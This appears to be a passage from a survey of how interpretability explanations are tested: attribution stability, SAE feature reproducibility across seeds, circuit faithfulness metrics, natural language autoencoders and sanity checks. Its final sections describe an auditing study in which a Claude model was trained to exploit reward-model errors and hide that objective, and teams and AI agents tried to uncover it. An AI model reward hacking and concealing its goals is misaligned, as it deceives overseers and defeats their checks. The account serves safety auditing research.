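*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes another way to compare explanations with a model's behaviour, used by Wiegreffe and colleagues. They add increasing noise to the input of a model that writes both an answer and an explanation. If the two come from the same reasoning, they should break down at about the same noise level. An explanation that stays intact long after the answers have become random would fail this test, though it would do very well on a test of stability alone.

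Yeh and colleagues measure faithfulness separately. Their infidelity score compares what the attribution predicts with what the model does when a change $I$ is subtracted from the input:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi(x) - [f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Lower scores are better for both infidelity and sensitivity. Yeh and colleagues proved that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its infidelity must be large for some nearby input. This supports the argument in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that searching for robust explanations helps to find faithful ones. A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful, however, since one that never changes is perfectly stable. On the ImageNet photos that Yeh and colleagues tested, the explanation with the lowest infidelity (0.04) also had the highest sensitivity (1.33). Its low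 infidelity is unsurprising because they designed it to minimise infidelity, but the result shows that the most faithful attribution can be the least stable.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to average the attributions of many slightly altered inputs, as SmoothGrad does with random noise. In the example with two incomes, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes $x_1$ the larger income in about 53% of the first couple's copies, so their average gradient is (0.53, 0.47). The second couple's is (0.47, 0.53), and the ratio falls from 100 to below 6.

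Averaging can make an explanation more or less faithful, depending on the size of the changes it has to predict. Suppose one of the first couple's incomes falls by 0.1. If $x_1$ falls, the output drops by only 0.01, because it then depends on the other income. The plain gradient predicts a drop of 0.1 and the average gradient 0.053. If $x_2$ falls, the output doesn't change, as the plain gradient predicts, but the average gradient predicts a drop of 0.047. Over the two cases, the average gradient has half the infidelity. But if the income falls by only 0.005, the plain gradient is exactly right in both cases, and the average gradient is wrong by nearly half that amount.

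Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing often lowered both sensitivity and infidelity on real images. For plain gradients on handwritten digits, it cut sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 but sensitivity stayed at 1.15. They also proved that smoothing reduces infidelity when, roughly, the model's behaviour varies much less than the explanation does and the errors at neighbouring inputs tend to cancel out.

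Results can differ under other measures of faithfulness. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) presents a smoothing method that slightly lowers the faithfulness of some explanations on traditional measures but greatly raises it on the robust measures the paper proposes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points to wider disagreement among such criteria, so the reliability of a claim that a remedy does not reduce faithfulness depends on the measure used.

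Developers can also train the model so that its attributions are more stable. Dombrowski and colleagues tested their three remedies, weight decay, rounded activation functions and a penalty on curvature, by adding noise to all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. With the remedies, the correlation between the maps before and after the noise rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for plain gradients and from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients. It rose from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. This method's high stability in the ordinary network is not necessarily a strength, because Dombrowski and colleagues cite research showing that many methods of this type barely respond to changes in the model's weights.

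Training for stability can lower the model's accuracy. Strong weight decay reduced accuracy drastically, and very smooth activation functions or a heavy curvature penalty also lowered it, though moderate weight decay raised it.

Training a model to resist attacks on its predictions does not reliably make its attributions more stable. Yeh and colleagues report that such training lowered both the sensitivity and the infidelity of gradients on images. But in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, a BERT model trained this way had the least stable attributions of the three models tested. They did not test the same model without the training, so another difference between the models could be the cause.

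For long prompts, Sengupta and colleagues propose to deal with repetition directly. Each passage $C_i$ gets credit only for the information about the output $T$ that the rest of the prompt lacks:

$$\mathrm{RISE}(C_i) = \frac{I(C_i;T \mid C_{\setminus i})}{\sum_j I(C_j;T \mid C_{\setminus j})}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, and $C_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without passage $i$. Repeating an instruction can no longer increase its score. But if the applicant states her income in both the form and a letter, neither statement adds anything to the other, so both score zero. Sengupta and colleagues prove this for exact copies, but it contradicts their claim that adding redundant text leaves the other scores unchanged, because adding the letter would cut the form's score to zero. The income would then get no credit in the explanation,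 even if it was the only reason for the rejection.

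## Tests of whether circuits, features and written explanations hold up

Explanations based on a model's activations depend on more choices than attributions do. Researchers choose which texts to use when studying a neuron, which random seed to use when training an SAE, and how to disable the parts of a model outside a circuit. They test how much a result depends on one of these choices by changing it and repeating the analysis.

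Instability undermines some claims but not others. Suppose a bank uses an SAE feature to flag applications that mention temporary work. If a second SAE has no such feature, the bank can still use the first. But if the bank claims that its model does not represent an applicant's sex, and its evidence is that one SAE has no feature for it, a second SAE with such a feature refutes the claim.

### Neurons on different texts

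People usually work out what a neuron responds to by reading the texts that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the answer can depend on the collection of texts. The researchers fed BERT, a Google language model from 2018, about 625,000 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia sentences, and novels. In this study, a "neuron" is one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final activation for a sentence, not a unit in a feed-forward block.

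Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active for those about the meaning of songs. Among the Wikipedia passages, it was most active for sentences that began with a date and described an event. In the novels, the sentences that activated it most described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated a neuron or were drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

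The annotators found patterns just as often (82%) when the researchers used a random direction in activation space instead of a neuron. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore not evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. The four sources also occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences furthest along the same direction have different topics in each source.

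Some patterns did carry over. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. For 5.9% of neuron-word pairs, the trend went the same way in the novels and in the Wikipedia passages, compared with about 3% expected by chance if the two sources were unrelated.

This instability invalidates a label based on only one kind of text, but it is easy to detect. A bank that labels a neuron using news articles, for example, needs to check the label again on loan applications.

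### Features that miss similar texts

The texts that activate a feature do not show which texts it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activate a feature and asked it to write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new snippets that activate it.

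Of 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new snippets, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The failures do not seem to be due to poor imitations. In a blinded check, people rated 79% of the snippets that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

Only 6% of the interpretable features were this insensitive, but the true share may be higher. The researchers excluded features that were very rare or that no longer activated on shortened texts, which removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. Developers need large SAEs to capture rare concepts, but the features in them may respond less reliably. A feature that misses some cases is still useful for finding examples of temporary work, but its failure to activate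 is weak evidence that an application mentions none.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested smaller changes. For each text, a language model wrote 50 versions with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, depending on the model and the SAE. The researchers also tracked a few individual features, including the strongest ones for each text, and no synonym switched any of them on or off. Words chosen to disrupt the features as much as possible changed them far more, although a probe for the text's general subject still worked nearly as well.

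An explanation that names the few strongest features should still hold after an ordinary change of wording, but differences between the full lists of features for two applicants may partly reflect their choice of synonyms.

### Different seeds, different features

An SAE starts training from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. The activations came from one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, and each SAE had 32,768 features.

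Features have no natural order, so the researchers matched them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. An algorithm paired the features of the two SAEs one-to-one so that the average similarity was as high as possible. It did this separately for the encoder vectors, which determine when a feature activates, and the decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

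The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two larger SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features slowly. In a group of nine small SAEs, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. An older SAE design, which uses the penalty on $\lVert f(h)\rVert_1$ given earlier, was more stable than the newer design that fixes the number of active features.

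Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can reconstruct a model's activations well without learning reproducible features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstructions from SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those from the 500-million-token SAE. But for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features closely matched between the two SAEs, compared with 29% when the smaller training set had 50 million tokens.

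One reason is that different sets of vectors can span the same subspace. Suppose one SAE has features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has features along (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no feature in one has a cosine similarity above 2/3 with any feature in the other, so no features count as shared under the 0.7 rule.

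Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Most features reappeared in either nearly all the other SAEs or almost none, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This rate is higher than Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps because these SAEs had only 16,384 features each and the matching rule used only decoder vectors. The features that rarely reappeared differed between SAEs but together spanned much the same subspace.

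The unstable features also had less effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features activate less often. Removing the unstable features still degraded the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Descriptions of the unstable features mentioned fragments of words far more often, whereas stable features tended to represent phrases and broader meanings.

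Those results are averages, so an unstable feature could still matter greatly for a few inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that rare features vary most across seeds, and recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable SAE by collecting features from many runs and keeping those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but building it required extra training runs.

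The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend on its random seed, so no single SAE lists all of a model's features. Researchers can still use a feature if it recurs across seeds and changes the output as expected when they alter it.

### How researchers disable the rest of a model

To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and measure how well the model still performs. For the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues compared the scores of the two names:

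$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F_{\text{Mary}} - F_{\text{John}}}{M_{\text{Mary}} - M_{\text{John}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $M$ stands for the scores from the full model and $F$ for the scores with everything outside the circuit disabled. They got 87%.

Researchers can disable part of a model in several ways. They can replace an activation with zero, with its average over many prompts, or with its value from another prompt. They can do this for a whole attention head or only one of its connections, and at every token or only some. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven studies and found that no two used the same combination. When they varied these choices for the Mary and John circuit, some scores rose above 100% and others fell below 0%. A score below 0% means that the wrong name was rated more likely than the correct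 one.

A circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model scores "Mary" above the alternative by 4 points on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit does so by 3 and 1. Averaging the differences before dividing gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found individual scores of tens of thousands of percent.

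These extreme scores are mostly harmless. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that such scores usually arise when the full model is almost equally likely to give either answer, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. They also found that, without this division, the gap between the circuit and the model tended to be smaller on these prompts.

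The choice of replacement can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text of the same length. Replacing its activation with the value from another such text changes nothing, so by that test the connection is not part of the circuit, but replacing it with zero destroys the information about position, so by that test it is. When Miller and colleagues scored three automated methods, each against the circuit that was correct for its own type of replacement, all three found the circuit perfectly.

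Researchers therefore cannot interpret a faithfulness score without knowing the procedure that produced it, or safely compare scores from studies that used different procedures. The circuits can still be useful if the procedure suits the question. Miller and colleagues suggest replacing activations with zero to find how GPT-2 predicts that a name should come next, and replacing them with averages to find how it selects which name.

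### Circuits as estimates from a sample

Researchers find a circuit using a limited set of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much the result would change with a different sample. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: the Mary and John sentence, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a year. In their main test, the bootstrap, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and searched for a circuit using each one.

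The overlap of two circuits was measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 15, the index is 15/25 = 0.6.

| What changed | Average overlap | Inputs on which the circuit's answer differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
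| A new dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb task. On that task, the circuits they found in one of the Llama models disagreed with the full model about three-quarters of the time, so they would be poor explanations even if they were stable.

The search settings mattered even more. On a year-completion task, two settings produced circuits with 28 and 10 connections in the same Llama model, and the circuits shared only 3 connections, an overlap of 0.086. Yet each agreed with the full model on about 80% of inputs, so accuracy was no basis for choosing between them. This is to be expected, given the proofs that several circuits can fit equally well.

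Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap under the bootstrap is above 0.8. They also found that circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in the smaller GPT-2, which raises doubts about applying these methods to frontier models.

Part of the variation comes from the shortcuts that reduce the computation needed for the search. When Méloux and colleagues patched each connection of GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of its effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. With attribution patching, one of these shortcuts, the standard deviation was often larger than the average effect.

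Wu and colleagues reduced this noise with a better formula. The standard method moves from one prompt to another in $K$ small steps and records the gradient $g_k$ at each step. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation $a$. Wu and colleagues multiply each gradient by the change that takes place during that step:

$$\text{standard: } (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{new: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

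Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there. If the gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second, the standard score is 1 and the new score is 2. The new score is right, because the activation changed only while the gradient was 2. In tests on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, circuits found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much under the new formula as under the standard one, and often more.

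The model itself seems to work differently when a prompt is reworded, so a better formula cannot remove the resulting variation. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in the verb task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups according to sentence pattern, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Méloux and colleagues may have found higher overlap under paraphrasing because they averaged over many prompts before selecting a circuit.

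This instability refutes the claim that one circuit explains a task regardless of wording. It also makes interventions risky. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model shifted towards singular ones. As a remedy, they tried models trained with very few nonzero weights, but these also used different circuits for different patterns. A bank that puts every application into a fixed form could still use a circuit found for that form, but it would have to find a new one for applications written as letters.

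### How natural language autoencoders work

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both parts of an NLA, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, from copies of the model they want to explain. The verbalizer is a full copy. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the software inserts the activation $h$ where a token's vector would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, $z$.

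The reconstructor is a copy of the model's layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It processes the description, and a final linear step turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of $h$. For the three Claude models in their main tests, the researchers used a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received activations as input. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the descriptions. So the NLA begins by imitating Claude's guesses about another model's processing.

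The main training then minimises the reconstruction loss, the average squared error of the estimate $AR(z)$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression: it estimates $h$ from the description, and the software adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The verbalizer cannot learn this way because choosing words is a series of discrete choices, and no gradient passes through them. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the reward

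$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert_2^2$$

For one activation, the verbalizer might write four descriptions that lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The average error is 0.35, so training makes the two descriptions with below-average errors more likely and the other two less likely. NLAs for open models were trained this way, with a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far from its starting style.

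They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An NLA that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The first stage of training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The text therefore fails to capture 20% to 40% of the variance. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that another researcher, Chalnev, independently arrived at a closely related design.

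### What the written explanations get wrong

Two models trained together could develop a private code, in which the reconstructor relies on passage order or odd word choices that mean nothing to a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the text.

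Cutting the text to two or three sentences did much more harm, as did removing claims that contradicted each other. The researchers expected this because both changes remove information. A tidier explanation can therefore be less complete, and contradictory statements may each contain some information about the activation.

A reconstructor that relies on meaning can still use false statements. To measure how often they occur, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims in each explanation and compare them with the input. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the subject. For example, the explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The name probably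 helped the reconstructor by pointing to the right topic.

Two signs help identify true claims. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases. Claims that also appeared in the explanations of earlier tokens were more often true. However, nearby tokens share much of their context, which could lead the verbalizer to repeat a mistake, so repetition is not independent confirmation.

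These tests cover only claims about the input. If an NLA's output describes the loan model as distrusting an applicant, nobody can check this by rereading the application. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activation does not contain.

Interventions offer a partial check. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet that ended in "grab it", and the model usually completed the rhyme with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results, $\Delta$, to the model's activation:

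$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h\rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled. The result could also mean only that adding a vector for "mouse" makes the word "mouse" more likely.

A second experiment avoids that objection. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers brought a penalty. Odd answers then became more common, and a random vector had less effect. The edit contained neither the word "odd" nor any number, so the explanation apparently captured something that influenced the choice. However, the model's behaviour here was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

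Because NLA explanations can include false details, a single statement from one is unusable as evidence about a decision, but a theme that recurs across tokens is still a good reason to run an experiment. If several explanations mention irregular earnings, the bank can change the earnings in the application and see whether the decision changes.

### The Jacobian lens and its corrections

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words. An older technique, the logit lens, does this by converting an earlier layer's activations into token scores as if they came from the final layer. This assumes that all layers represent information in the same way, and the results for early layers are often unreadable.

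The Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every token position $t$ in them, and every position $t'$ at or after $t$. After the model's usual normalisation, the matrix $W_U$ converts the result into token scores. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, these words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

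The lens always gives the same list for the same activation, whereas an NLA samples its words and can write a different explanation each time. The main findings also held across different numbers of prompts and changes to other details of the calculation. But the lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Averaging can also hide an effect. If an activation makes "refund" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half, the two effects cancel and the word does not appear.

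By October, researchers had found a fault in the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that it gives every token position the same weight, so positions with very noisy gradients corrupt the result. Their corrected version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group, and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor lists.

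The J++ lens also includes an earlier correction called the R-lens, which replaces ordinary gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation to improve results for early layers. A final filter removes words that seem spurious, which makes the lists easier to read but requires the analyst to make another choice. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

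The corrected lens can reveal concepts that the original missed, so a word's absence from the original's list is poor evidence that the model does not represent the concept. Researchers can directly test a word that does appear with a method from the July paper. They swap the parts of an activation that correspond to that word and another, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

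## Tests against known answers and simple baselines

An explanation that is stable and takes little compute to produce may still be false. To check this, researchers need a case where they already know something about the right answer. They can randomize a model's weights to erase what it learned, or train something specific into the model and see whether an interpretability method finds it. They can also compare the method with a much simpler one that does the same job.

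### Attributions for scrambled models

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. They compared each method's attribution maps before and after. A faithful map should change greatly, because the randomised network no longer recognises anything.

The maps from plain gradients changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. But the maps from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in a picture without using a model.

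With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the structure of the input dominates such maps. Integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between each pixel and a baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore always scores zero, whatever the model has learned, and a white digit on a black background leaves its outline in every map.

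In a second test, the researchers trained new models on shuffled labels until the models had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. If a map of a CT scan looks the same whether the model learned from real or random diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The result depends partly on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random model. The plain gradient also passed. In a photo of a single bird, a good map and an edge detector may both highlight the bird, so they are hard to tell apart. A failed test is therefore a good reason not to use a method on similar images, but it does not prove that the method's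 maps never depend on the model. Passing is also weak evidence that the maps are correct, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

### Readable features in untrained networks

SAEs have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge which marked words activated the feature.

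In the larger models, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers replaced the vector for each word with fresh noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. The random networks were apparently preserving structure already in the text.

Heap and colleagues found that features in random and trained networks differed in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens, which they measured using entropy. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A feature that fires only on the word "loan" is easy to describe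 and gets a high score, but it provides no more information than a text search.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. One baseline fixed the decoder vectors at random values. Another let them move during training but kept their cosine similarity to the random starting values at 0.8 or above. This second baseline scored 0.88 for feature readability, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE, and its features worked at least as well for editing facts in the model.

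The second baseline is less random than it sounds, because a vector can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random vectors in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could still align the features with meaningful directions far better than chance would. SAEs with completely fixed decoders had a clearly lower editing score, at 0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.74. But even these SAEs matched an ordinary one, with an accuracy of 0.70, when the researchers picked the single best feature for recognising a concept, and among more than 70,000 features, one will often fit by chance.

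### Measuring a finding against chance

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many locations in the brain that some were bound to show a response by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research produces similar false findings, and proposes a statistical test for them.

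The researcher applies the same method to the trained model and to $B$ randomised versions of it, and scores each result, for example by the accuracy of a probe. If $T_{obs}$ is the score for the trained model and $T^{(b)}$ the score for the $b$-th random one, then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{obs}\}}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 random models does as well as the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If two of them do, it is 3/21, or about 0.14, and the finding could easily be due to chance.

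The paper applies the test to BERT, using 100 random versions of the model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but no layer did significantly better than the random versions. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. A third experiment used Pythia 160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names, and it randomised the layers but kept the learned word vectors. These vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. The figure fell to 38% after random layers, and the last layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones.

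BERT may still have information about sentiment despite these failures, because words such as "awful" are in the review and a probe can detect them even after they pass through random layers. Likewise, a probe for an applicant's sex would succeed on a random model if the applications contained "Mrs". The bank would learn that its model receives this information, which the bank already knew, but not that the model learned to use it during training.

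This kind of control takes little compute, even for large models. Researchers can shuffle the labels or randomly rotate the activations at one layer, which takes at most one additional forward pass. However, each control tests something different, and an explanation that beats all of them may not be the only one that fits.

### Planted features

Researchers know that random networks contain no learned mechanism to find. They can also build data in which they know every feature. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations by adding about 20 features at a time, drawn from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and the correct number active at once, two numbers that nobody knows for a real model.

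When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth type, which fixes the number of active features for every input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, this fourth type recovered 99.9%, while one of the others found only 3 of 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, even if superposition is real. But the artificial features were independent, while concepts in real text tend to occur together.

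### A hidden objective and four teams

A more realistic test is to train a whole model to have an objective and hide it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such an experiment. One group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from its reward model, the AI system that imitates human judges by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. They taught Claude about all 52 through artificial documents and then trained it to exploit 47. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it never to reveal why it behaved this way.

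Four teams who did not know about the training then investigated the model. They had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and one had no access to the data. The teams could talk to the model and trick it into completing a fake private note. Those with access to the data could search it, and some teams could use SAEs. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list the 52 errors.

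The three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. The key step was finding the small set of documents about reward models. The teams could then read the list or ask the model for it. On the fastest team, one researcher needed 90 minutes. The team gave the model the prompt "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", looked at the active SAE features, and found one that also responded to the documents.

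Anthropic's researchers found that an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, found the documents from the same prompt as well as SAEs did. The search didn't use the model, so this result doesn't show that SAEs can reveal a model's secrets. SAEs did help in a harder case. A semantic search for an omelette recipe with chocolate found only other recipes, while the features active as the model wrote the recipe included some about errors in reward models. Switching these features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate.

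Four teams are too few to rank the tools, but the results suggest that the training data mattered more than any method for looking inside the model. This is a problem for outside auditors, who rarely get to see that data.

### The audit repeated with AI agents

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could play it many times with different tools. An agent won if its report showed that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers had first adjusted its instructions until its grades matched theirs on 22 of the reports. The researchers trained the SAEs and NLAs on general text that did not include the artificial documents.

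| Training data the agent could search | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 12–15% of runs won with NLAs, under 3% without them |
| All of it | NLAs raised the win rate, SAEs did not |
| Only the general text and artificial documents from the first stage of training | Search alone did well, and NLAs added nothing |

The percentages come from Anthropic's summary of the work. The improvement without training data is the most important result because no earlier tool had reliably achieved this. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and an NLA explanation then described this as a known bias of reward models.

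Agents with all the training data did worse than agents with only the first part, because they assumed the fault came from later training and spent their time searching there. Agents with only the first part often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once.

A win rate of 12% is more useful if an auditor can run the method repeatedly. Ten independent runs would include at least one success about 72% of the time, although the auditor would still have to work out which report was right.

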